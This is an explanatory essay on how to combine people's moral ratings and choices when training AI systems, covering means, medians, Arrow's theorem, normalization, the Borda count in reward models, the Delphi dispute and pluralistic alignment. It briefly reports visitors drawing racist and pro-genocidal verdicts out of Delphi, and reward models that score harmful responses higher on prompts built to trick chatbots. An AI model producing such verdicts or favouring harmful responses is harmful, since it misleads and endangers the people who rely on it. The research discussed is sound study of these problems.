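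*Moral Orientation and Calibration* infers the dimensions from the wording of the comments, so it can't show which values people had in mind. A more direct method would be to ask each annotator to rate each value and also give an overall rating. With ratings from many cases, a researcher could estimate how much each value contributes to Ruth's overall ratings. For the friend's speech, Ruth could rate honesty and kindness and leave the overall rating blank.

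## What happens when different people's ratings are combined?

Dana finds out that a colleague has been padding his expenses. She could report him or warn him privately. Five people rate how acceptable each option would be, from 1 to 5.

| | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Ben | Mia | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report him | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Warn him | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 2 |

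Three of the five people prefer reporting, so it wins a majority vote. It also has the higher median (the middle rating), and three people rate it 3 or more, compared with two for warning. But warning has the higher mean. An AI system trained to match the mean of these ratings would therefore give Dana the opposite advice from one trained to match the majority.

Now suppose Ben and Mia had rated reporting 2 and warning 3. They would still prefer warning, but the mean would favor reporting by 2.6 to 2.4. The mean depends on how large the gaps between their ratings are relative to the others' gaps. If Ben's original four-point gap expresses no stronger a view than Ruth's one-point gap, the mean gives him four times her influence without good reason. Using the mean therefore requires ratings that are comparable between people.

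### Gaps and levels

The median also needs comparable ratings. Suppose Ruth rated more generously than in the table, giving reporting a 5 and warning a 4. She would still prefer reporting by one point, but the median for warning would rise from 2 to 4 while the median for reporting stayed at 3, so warning would now win. The mean would still favor warning by one point, because both of Ruth's ratings rose by the same amount.

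| Rule | Ratings in the table | Ben and Mia give 2 and 3 | Ruth gives 5 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Report | Report | Report |
| Median | Report | Report | Warn |
| Share rating 3 or more | Report | Report | Tie |
| Mean | Warn | Report | Warn |

Ranking acts by their mean rating requires a one-point gap to represent the same difference for everyone. Ranking them by the median requires each number to mark the same level of acceptability for everyone. Counting the people who give an act at least a 3 requires them to agree only on what a 3 means, which is easier if the scale labels it as the border between acceptable and unacceptable. A majority vote requires no comparison between people, but it may not produce a winner when there are more than two options.

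### Arrow's theorem

Dana could also say nothing. Imagine that three of her coworkers rank the options as follows:

- The first prefers reporting to warning, and warning to saying nothing.
- The second prefers warning to saying nothing, and saying nothing to reporting.
- The third prefers saying nothing to reporting, and reporting to warning.

Two of the three prefer reporting to warning, two prefer warning to saying nothing, and two prefer saying nothing to reporting. Whatever Dana does, a majority would rather she did something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

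The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, lists the conditions that Arrow thought any reasonable method of combining rankings should meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** whatever rankings people have, the method produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
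- **Independence:** the combined ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. Majority voting fails the first condition because of Condorcet's paradox.

Ratings contain more information than rankings, but the economist Sen proved that the theorem still applies to them if each person's numbers are meaningful only to that person. Roberts (2006) explains why in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Ben rates warning four points above reporting. To tell whether that gap is large, we have to compare it with another gap. We can't use the gap between two of his other ratings, because the independence condition forbids using other options.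 We can't use Ruth's gap either, because we have assumed that comparisons between people are meaningless. We can use only the fact that Ben prefers warning, which we already knew from his ranking.

Being able to compare numbers between people does help, and Sen notes that even comparing levels is enough. Roberts describes which methods then satisfy Arrow's conditions. If only gaps are comparable and everyone counts equally, the method has to add up people's numbers, which gives the same ranking as the mean. If only levels are comparable and everyone counts equally, the method has to judge each option by the number at one fixed position when the numbers are sorted, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the middle. The possible methods therefore include taking the median and judging every act by its harshest rater.

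### Are moral ratings comparable?

Sen was mainly concerned with people's welfare, where some comparisons are easy. In his example, Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. We can be sure of this even if we can't compare everyone's welfare exactly. Sen calls this kind of limited comparison partial comparability.

Partial comparability is also enough for some moral ratings. In the original table, Ben and Mia together put warning ahead by 8 points, while Ruth, Omar and Lena together put reporting ahead by 3. Warning wins unless a point from one of those three is worth more than about 2.7 points from Ben or Mia. When Ben and Mia give ratings of 2 and 3, reporting wins by only 3 to 2, and the result changes if a point from either of them is worth more than 1.5 points from the others. Researchers could report these thresholds next to a ranking by mean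 rating to show which results survive modest differences in how people use the scale.

But Ben's rating of 5 doesn't measure his welfare. He may gain nothing if Dana's colleague gets off with a warning. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) make a similar distinction about wine judges, who may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits. They think grades can be combined if the judges share a "common language", in which "good" or "excellent" means the same to all of them. For moral ratings, a common language seems closer to what we need than a comparison of welfare.

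Wine and gymnastics judges learn a common language through training and practice. Most moral annotators get a page of instructions, and people who rate a prank as harshly as a war crime clearly aren't using the numbers in one agreed way. Balinski and Laraki acknowledge that how to define a common language in general is an open question. The labels on a moral scale probably make ratings partly comparable, especially around the border between acceptable and unacceptable, but they do less to fix the size of the gaps between points on the scale.

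People may also disagree about how to compare ratings. Ruth might think Ben always exaggerates, and Ben might think Ruth is timid. Sen points out that if such comparisons are only opinions, somebody has to combine those opinions too, which is another problem of the same kind.

### Giving everyone an equal say

Researchers can rescale each person's ratings by a fixed rule instead of finding out how different people's ratings compare. Range normalization sets each person's lowest rating to 0 and highest to 1. Variance normalization divides each person's ratings by their standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from that person's average), so that everyone's ratings have the same spread.

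With only two acts, both methods turn the mean into a majority vote. Range normalization changes both Ruth's 2 and 3 and Ben's 1 and 5 into 0 and 1. Reporting then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If a researcher rescales the ratings separately for every pair of acts, she can also get Condorcet's cycles. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that every method of this type can produce cycles if it rescales separately for each decision. They prefer to rescale once, over all the decisions a person might face, which also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another.

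The two methods can disagree when people rate more acts. Suppose Lena and Omar rate the same ten acts. Lena gives five of them a 1 and five a 5. Omar gives eight a 3, one a 1 and one a 5. His 5 is for giving a kidney to a stranger, which Lena gives a 1 because she worries about the donor's children. Lena gives a white lie a 5, and Omar gives it a 3. Should the kidney donation or the white lie rank higher?

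Lena and Omar both use the whole scale, so range normalization leaves their relative influence unchanged. Lena's gap of four points outweighs Omar's gap of two, and the white lie wins. But the standard deviation is 2 for Lena's ratings and about 0.89 for Omar's. After variance normalization, Lena's gap is 4 / 2 = 2 and Omar's is 2 / 0.89 ≈ 2.24, so giving the kidney wins. Variance normalization gives Omar more influence in the rare cases where he sees a large moral difference.

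MacAskill and colleagues think variance normalization is the best way to give everyone an equal say. They measure a person's influence by how far that person's ratings are from uniform, because someone who gives every act the same rating has no effect on the ranking. If that distance is the ordinary straight-line one, people have equal influence when their ratings have equal variance. But a different measure of distance leads to range normalization, and they admit that the ordinary one isn't obviously correct. Another of their arguments, based on how much a little extra voting power would be worth to each side, also favors variance normalization in the version they consider most natural.

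They mostly discuss a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they also intend their methods for combining different people's preferences. They consider the objection that some theories have higher stakes than others, and that we can't be unfair to a theory. We can be unfair to people, so the case for an equal say seems stronger when combining people's ratings. But the reason for rescaling matters. A researcher might believe that everyone's moral views are equally strong, which is a factual claim that could be false. Or she might accept that Ben feels more strongly than Ruth and still think it fair to give them equal influence.

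Either way, the result depends on the list of acts. If Ruth rated only atrocities and Lena rated only table manners, normalization would treat the differences Lena sees as equal in size to those Ruth sees. Raters can also gain influence by lying. Under variance normalization, Ben could give a 3 to every act he doesn't care about, which would make his ratings vary less, so the rescaling would stretch the gaps he does care about. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post by one of their collaborators, states that no normalization is immune to lying if it avoids dictatorship and never chooses an option when another would be better for everyone.

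### The median and exaggeration

Suppose Ben and Mia really think reporting deserves a 2 and warning a 3. If Dana follows the mean, they can get the result they want by rating them 1 and 5 instead, which produces the ratings in the first table. If she follows the median, exaggerating doesn't help them, because reporting has a median of 3 and warning a median of 2 either way.

The median resists exaggeration because it depends on which side of it a rating falls, not how far away the rating is. Ben's honest 2 for reporting is already below the median, so lowering it to 1 doesn't pull the median down. He could move the median only by giving a rating above 3, and that could only raise it. Balinski and Laraki prove that, among continuous methods that treat all raters and options equally and meet a few other basic conditions, only those that pick the rating at a fixed position when the ratings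 are sorted have this property. They prefer the median because it makes successful manipulation least likely when some people want to raise a result and others want to lower it.

The guarantee covers people who want each act's result to be as close as possible to their honest rating, but it doesn't fully cover those who care only about which act wins. Ruth rated reporting 5 and warning 4, and warning won with a median of 4 to reporting's 3. If she lowers her rating of warning to 1, its median falls to 2 and reporting wins. She can't also raise reporting's median, because her rating of it is already above 3. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method in this family can fully prevent such manipulation, but that with methods like the median, one person can never both lower the leading option's result and raise that of an option she prefers.

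Paid annotators may have little reason to manipulate a research dataset, but people have more reason to manipulate their feedback when it shapes a chatbot that millions use. Some people already use moral ratings to show where they stand.

The median gets this resistance by ignoring some strong opinions. If Ben and Mia give reporting a 1 because they think it would be a terrible betrayal, the median is still 3. In a moral dataset, we might want a strong minority objection to affect the combined rating. Medians also produce many ties on a short scale. In 2006, 60 judges tested Balinski and Laraki's method on 1,247 wines, mostly in juries of five. They had five grades to choose from, from "mediocre" to "excellent", but used just three of them 97% of the time. One of the wine experts concluded that the method distinguished the wines correctly but needed more grades.

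Under the traditional method in that competition, judges scored 14 attributes of each wine, and the points were added up. Balinski and Laraki report strong evidence that judges worked backwards, choosing an overall grade and then assigning points that added up to it. Moral annotators who rate honesty and kindness separately might do the same.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training a reward model on different people's pairwise choices in effect combines their preferences using a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to her favorite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last.

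Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena rank reporting first, warning second and saying nothing last, while Ben and Mia rank warning first, saying nothing second and reporting last.

| | Ruth, Omar and Lena | Ben and Mia | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| Warn | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| Say nothing | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

Reporting beats each of the other options by three votes to two, but warning wins the Borda count. If everyone compares every pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for warning, 1.24 for reporting and 0 for saying nothing. These scores predict that 58% of people will choose warning over reporting, although 60% chose reporting. This happens because the model gives warning only one score, which rises above reporting's when all five people choose warning over saying nothing.

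If the dataset left out "say nothing", reporting would beat warning by 60% to 40%. Including it makes warning win, even though everyone thinks saying nothing is worse than warning. The Borda count therefore fails Arrow's independence condition, and the order of two acts in a moral dataset can depend on which other acts the researchers included.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If Ruth and Omar falsely rank saying nothing above warning, warning drops to 5 points and reporting wins with 6.

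A model trained on ratings to minimize squared error learns the mean rating, which would be 2.2 for reporting and 3.2 for warning. The Borda count instead replaces each person's ratings with their ranks, so extreme opinions count for less. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, who need the information badly. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point from reading it and 20% each gain 10. The mean effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favoring whichever minority has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

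Pooled comparisons and mean ratings put the options in the same order if people's disagreements vary in the same random way from one option to the next. But when each person always picks the option she rates higher, no general method can recover the order of the means from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a dataset mixes two standards. Annotators had chosen the more helpful chatbot response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The team then had reward models score pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained only on harmlessness 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%.

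They then trained models to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. When they ranked responses by the bottom of one model's range, the harmful response scored higher 13.4% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary single-score model. When they used the average of the range, the harmful response scored higher 32.1% of the time, which was worse than the ordinary model. Representing the disagreement therefore helped only when the researchers chose the more cautious score. The disagreement in this test came from different instructions, so the result isn't direct evidence about people with different moral values.

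### Can choices reveal the average?

People don't always make the same choice, and their inconsistency can reveal how strong their preferences are. If Ruth only slightly prefers reporting, she will sometimes choose warning, while Ben, who strongly prefers warning, will almost never choose reporting. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how well pooled comparisons can be used to maximize people's average utility when each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores. "Distortion" compares the best achievable average utility with what a given method achieves, and a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

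Suppose the gaps in our first table are differences in Bradley–Terry scores. Ruth, Omar and Lena then choose reporting 73% of the time, and Ben and Mia choose it about 2% of the time. Overall, 55% of the choices favor warning, which agrees with the mean, although three of the five people prefer reporting. But the probability of choosing the preferred option levels off as the gap grows. If Ruth, Omar and Lena preferred reporting by 2 points instead of 1, they would choose it 88% of the time, and 54% of all choices would favor reporting, even though the gaps favoring warning would still total 8 points and those favoring reporting only 6.

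*Distortion of AI Alignment* notes that many repeated choices from one person would reveal her scores, up to a constant, but that this doesn't help when each anonymous user provides a single comparison. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that average utility can't be recovered from one comparison per person, and examines how many times each person would have to repeat a comparison. In our example, we could ask Ruth and Ben the same question many times, estimate each person's gap from how often they change their answer, and average the gaps. This is slow, and people may remember their earlier answers. It also assumes that consistent choices reflect strong preferences, but people consistently judge stealing $110 to be worse than stealing $100 even though they see little difference between the two.

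Researchers still dispute how much is lost in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply to the distortion result whose title describes the usual training on human feedback as "a decent utilitarian aligner". All of this work also takes average utility as the goal, whereas a developer who wants the majority's choice would count the 54% for reporting as a success.

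### The same mean with and without disagreement

The mean and the median can both hide disagreement. If five people all rate one act 3 and rate another 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, both acts have a mean and a median of 3.

Other rules separate the two acts. One compares the share of people who rate each act at least 3, which is 100% for the first act and 60% for the second. Balinski and Laraki break ties by removing the median rating from each list and taking the median of what remains, using the lower of the two middle ratings if the number is even. Removing one 3 from each list leaves 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 5, 5. The new medians are 3 and 1, so the first act, on which everyone agrees, ranks higher.

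A researcher could also subtract a penalty for disagreement. The second act's ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so subtracting half of that from the mean would give a score of 2.1. This assumes that disagreement counts against an act, which is a moral view. Someone who thinks people should decide for themselves about assisted dying might see disagreement as a reason to leave the choice open.

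How a rule can penalize disagreement also depends on what the numbers mean. Roberts shows that if only comparisons of gaps and levels are meaningful, a rule can't become stricter as disagreement grows. For instance, if it treats scores of 10 and 10 as equal to 8 and 14, it must also treat them as equal to 6 and 18, because doubling each score's distance from 10 doesn't change how the gaps compare. A rule that tolerates mild disagreement but rejects any act that someone rates 1 therefore works only if a 1 has a fixed meaning, such as "never acceptable".

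Pairwise comparisons are even less suited to such rules. As Flanigan and Si note, Ge and colleagues (2026) show that a few pairwise choices per person can't provide the information about a population that a rule sensitive to inequality requires.

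## Should there be a single target at all?

Suppose a researcher settles on the mean and tells Dana that warning her colleague scores 3.2 and reporting him 2.2. Dana could reasonably ask why five other people's ratings should decide what she does. If she wants to predict how the office will react, the ratings are useful evidence. If the five of them run the company together, it might be fair to give each of them a say. But if she wants to know what is right, she needs a reason to think that an average of moral opinions is a guide to it. She would need the same reason to rely on a model that reproduces the average perfectly, because the model only predicts what people think.

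### The dispute over Delphi

The best-known argument about this gap concerns Delphi, a system that gives short moral verdicts. For example, it answers "helping a friend spread fake news" with "it's bad". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. On new examples, its output matched the workers' labels 92.8% of the time.

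Jiang and colleagues call their aim descriptive, meaning that they want Delphi to predict people's moral judgments and don't claim that those judgments are correct. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgments of many cases and looking for the patterns behind them. They started from examples instead of principles partly because AI systems have trouble applying abstract rules that conflict, as "don't lie" and "don't hurt your loved ones" do when a lie would spare someone's feelings. Researchers who write the principles themselves also have to rely more on their own moral views.

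After Delphi's public release in 2021, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts out of it, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking anything.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better answers would not have solved the problem with Delphi. Calling an act wrong means saying that people shouldn't do it, so they think a system that outputs moral judgments can't be merely descriptive. In their view, Delphi turns most crowdworkers' disapproval of an act into a verdict against it. They call this "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or argue back. Societies came to condemn slavery because some people disputed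 what most others believed, and a system that repeats current opinion leaves no room for such disputes.

In a later version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi's developers replied that the World Values Survey has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They think we can read Delphi's output the same way. Showing that everyone should follow the most common opinion would take a further argument. They don't offer one, and they don't want people to use Delphi to make decisions.

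The comparison fits Delphi's training data better than its output. A survey might report that 70% of people in a country disapprove of something, but Delphi outputs "it's wrong", without a percentage or any mention of whose opinion it is. Delphi also predicts how people would judge new cases instead of reporting answers they gave, and its predictions can be wrong. It labeled genocide "okay" if it creates jobs, which is surely not what most crowdworkers think.

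The objection would be much weaker if the output were "about 70% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong". That output could still influence people because, as *Can Machines Learn Morality?* acknowledges, people are more likely to say that others should avoid an action if they believe most people do avoid it. But this is equally true of ordinary surveys, which few people would ban.

Delphi's developers didn't treat the crowd as the final authority either. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every denial as an error. Delphi denied 1.3% of the statements. After they trained a new version on extra examples, many of them about gender, race and other social identities, the error rate fell to 0.7%. Crowdworkers labeled these examples too, but the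 researchers had chosen the topics and the standard of success. They were right to correct the prejudice, but doing so was a moral decision, so the new version doesn't simply describe what a crowd thinks.

Jiang and colleagues defend such corrections by pointing to Rawls's later work, in which principles of justice can overrule widely held judgments and judgments can lead us to revise the principles. They also rely on this back-and-forth, called reflective equilibrium, to answer another objection from Talat and colleagues, that people's conflicting judgments can't add up to a consistent ethical system. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers have always started from inconsistent intuitions. That is true, but philosophers remove the inconsistencies by giving arguments and changing their minds, and training a model to predict people's answers includes no such step.

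### Crowds and moral truth

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* suggests that philosophers who believe in objective moral truths could see averaging as a way to approach them, much as the average of many guesses can come close to the number of marbles in a jar. The developers don't say whether they agree. Talat and colleagues discuss a similar case, a contest in which the average guess at an ox's weight was almost exactly right, but draw the opposite conclusion. We can weigh an ox, but we have no such check on a moral judgment, and they think it is a mistake to treat the two as the same kind of question.

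Even if there are moral truths, an average approaches them only when people's errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 101 people vote on whether an act is wrong, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Adding voters strengthens whatever tendency they share, and the vote count doesn't show whether that tendency is toward the right answer. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which is a majority view in some parts of Europe. Asking more people there would only make the prejudiced result more certain.

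Fairness remains a reason to follow an average, but only when the raters are the people the decision affects, or represent them. Dana's coworkers might be entitled to a say in how their office handles padded expenses, but crowdworkers who labeled similar cases for a few cents each are not.

### Training on every answer

If no average has special authority, a researcher could make the whole distribution of answers the target. The model then outputs a probability q for each possible answer, and training lowers a loss called cross-entropy:

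loss = −Σ p_k log q_k

Here p_k is the share of people who gave answer k. Suppose 60% of people accept an act. A model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 95% has a loss of 1.23, so training pushes the model toward 60%. If the researcher first replaces the votes with the majority verdict, the losses become 0.51 and 0.05, and training pushes the model toward certainty.

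The same formula works for ratings. With a five-point scale, the model learns the share of people who chose each point, which can show both how bad people think an act is and how much they disagree. Talat and colleagues caution that even a very good model of this kind would only reproduce a poll of the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it. Keeping every answer also doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. When Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings, keeping every rating worked only slightly better than averaging the ratings.

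A distribution doesn't show who holds which view. Jury learning keeps this information by training a model to predict how each annotator would label a new case. The user then specifies a jury. For a comment that mocks wheelchair users, she might ask for twelve jurors, including four who use a wheelchair. The system picks annotators who fit, predicts their votes and combines them. The method still aggregates votes, but the user has to decide explicitly whose votes count. The predictions may be poor for annotators who labeled only a few cases, and four jurors can't represent the views of all wheelchair users.

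Researchers can also ask a question that brings out more of the disagreement. May, Flek and Welch (2024), in *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*, took 898 statements containing a number from Delphi's training data and asked 30 people for the range of numbers over which the verdict would hold. For "You shouldn't spend _ dollars on jewelry", one person gave every amount and another gave $5,000 and up. If the statement had mentioned $6,000, both would have agreed with it, and a yes/no label would have missed the difference. On average, the overlap between two ranges was only 39% of the total they covered. The method also gives some information about degree without a rating scale, because it shows how far a case can change before a person's verdict does. But it works only for cases that involve a suitable number.

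### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, uses three definitions of a pluralistic model. An Overton model presents the range of reasonable views in a single answer. A steerable model answers from whatever viewpoint it is given. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population do.

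Suppose Dana asks a chatbot what to do about a colleague. An Overton answer would explain why some people would report him and others would warn him first. A steerable model could answer as someone who puts loyalty above rules. A distributional model based on her five coworkers would recommend reporting him 60% of the time and warning him the other 40%.

Distributional models are useful for predicting survey results, but they would be a strange source of advice. Dana will probably ask only once, so the view she gets would depend on chance. If 5% of a population approved of beating children, the model would recommend it to one in twenty parents who asked.

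An Overton answer can leave such views out, but then somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, which again raises the question of whose judgment counts. An Overton answer can also make a lopsided dispute look even. May and colleagues quote a suggested answer that begins "Many think it's not okay" and adds that others find it acceptable, which gives at least a rough idea of the split.

*Steerable Pluralism* describes one way to build a steerable model. A user sets a target from 0 to 1 for each moral value, a language model scores several possible responses on the same values, and the system picks the response closest to the target. Suppose the target is 1 for care and 0 for authority. A response that scores 0.8 and 0.5 is √(0.2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.54 away, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.1 is √(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.51 away. The system picks the second, although the first scores higher on care.

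The labels for testing this system still combine people's judgments. Three annotators scored each response −1, 0 or +1 for each value, and the researchers added up the scores so that conflicting answers would cancel out. If one annotator thinks a response respects loyalty, another thinks it violates loyalty and the third finds loyalty irrelevant, the response gets the same label as if all three had found loyalty irrelevant. A model can therefore be steered toward many viewpoints even though its developers have averaged away disagreement about what each viewpoint implies.

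Most people would struggle to describe their values as six numbers. Sorensen instead uses one model to infer a value profile, a short description in ordinary language, from a person's earlier judgments. A second model predicts the person's new judgments from the profile. For Ruth, the profile might read "values honesty, but forgives lies that protect someone's feelings". The profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the judgments they came from. Grouping people by their profiles also predicted judgments far better than grouping them into the same number of demographic groups. Ruth can read her profile and correct it, which she couldn't do with a long list of numbers inside a model.

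Steering suits decisions that mainly concern the person asking. It is less suitable when Dana is deciding what to do about her colleague, who could lose his job and might object if she judged him by a profile she chose.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, tests whether existing models reflect people's disagreements without such methods. It uses the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which the researchers built from 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on the forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Language models train on that forum and might remember its verdicts, so the researchers had a model rewrite each post and dropped every post that the model still recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 yes/no judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgment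 includes a written reason.

The researchers asked each model about a dilemma once for every human judgment of it, then compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. If 60% of the human answers and 90% of a model's answers are "acceptable", the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap averaged about 25 points for OpenAI's GPT models, 28 for Anthropic's Claude models and 22 for a panel that mixed ten models. Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain age and gender didn't help. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

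The models came close to people when people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the gap was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, and even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

We would expect this pattern from any system that picks one side. One that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. One that tossed a coin would be off by 45 points in the first case and 5 in the second. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of consensus, so both systems would be off by about 25 points on average, the same as the GPT models. An average gap of 25 points is therefore a poor result, and only the breakdown by consensus shows that the models weren't guessing.

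The reasons differed too. Of the 60 kinds of value in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the ten most common made up 81.6% of the values in the models' reasons but 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' values and 5.5% of people's. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because for a typical dilemma, 32 people with different lives wrote the human reasons, while a single model wrote 32 answers.

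The researchers then gave the panel a few values to use for each answer, picked at random according to how often people mention them on that topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in the most divisive dilemmas. The 5-point gap looks too small even for a perfect model, because two random samples of 32 people from an evenly divided population would typically differ by about 10 points. Still, the overall improvement is large and suggests that models can represent more disagreement than they normally show.

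All of this uses binary labels. The dataset shows that researchers can measure moral disagreement without a rating scale if they have enough verdicts for each case and keep them all. But vote shares measure consensus, not how bad people think an act is. The evidence of value pluralism comes from the written reasons.

### Disagreement or noise

As with pairwise choices, a split vote can reflect either firm disagreement or wavering. If 70% of people accept Dana's lie about the wedding speech, the other 30% may firmly reject it, or each person may have a 70% chance of accepting it on any given day.

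We can tell whether a 70/30 split comes from noise or disagreement by asking the same people again after they have had time to forget their answers. Two people picked at random will give different verdicts 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If people also change their own verdicts 42% of the time, the split is all noise, and if they never change them, it is all disagreement.

The truth will usually lie in between. Suppose people change their verdicts 18% of the time, and that everyone has a firm view but mistakenly gives the opposite answer with probability e. The chance that someone gives two different answers is then 2e(1 − e), which is 18% when e is 10%. If a share s of people accept the lie, the share who say so is 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). This is 70% when s is 75%, so the real split is 75 to 25, and the mistakes made it look like 70 to 30.

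Researchers can do a similar calculation with repeated ratings. If the average squared difference is 2 between two people's ratings of the same act and 0.5 between one person's two ratings of it, then a quarter of the variation is noise and three quarters comes from lasting differences between people. Those differences may not all be moral, since Lena could be harsher than Ruth every time only because she uses the scale differently. When three people each rate an act once, as in *MM-SCALE*, researchers can't separate noise, moral disagreement and differences in how people use the scale.

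Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, either. Ruth might accept the lie on Monday and reject it on Friday because she is torn between honesty and kindness, or because she has thought about it and changed her mind. Researchers who average her answers would lose evidence of her inner conflict. They could ask her why she changed her answer.

### Having to act

One practical objection to keeping the whole distribution is that it only postpones the choice of an aggregation rule. A system that has to act, such as one that moderates posts or drives a car, must turn the distribution into one decision, and every way of doing so is an aggregation rule, including picking an answer at random.

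Someone has to choose a rule, but there are good reasons to choose it later. Different decisions may call for different rules. A hospital might let a few strong objections block an irreversible action and use a majority vote for minor matters. It can do both if it has the individual ratings, but not if it has only their means. With the individual ratings, it can also change a rule that works badly without asking everyone again.

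Postponing the choice also makes it easier to challenge. Talat and colleagues argue that nobody is accountable for the verdicts of a system like Delphi, because each crowdworker judged only a few cases and had no control over how the system used those judgments. If an organization publishes people's answers and its rule for combining them, others can dispute that specific rule and ask the organization to defend it. This still falls short of the debate that Talat and colleagues want, because votes and ratings contain no arguments.

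These benefits disappear if the choice is hidden. A chatbot might learn the whole distribution and still give everyone the most common answer because that is the default setting. Its developers would then have adopted a voting rule without discussing it. Suppose instead that Dana's company publishes the five ratings and the rule it uses, and its software recommends a warning because that option has the higher mean. Ruth, Omar and Lena can then see that most people preferred reporting, and ask the company why it didn't follow the majority.
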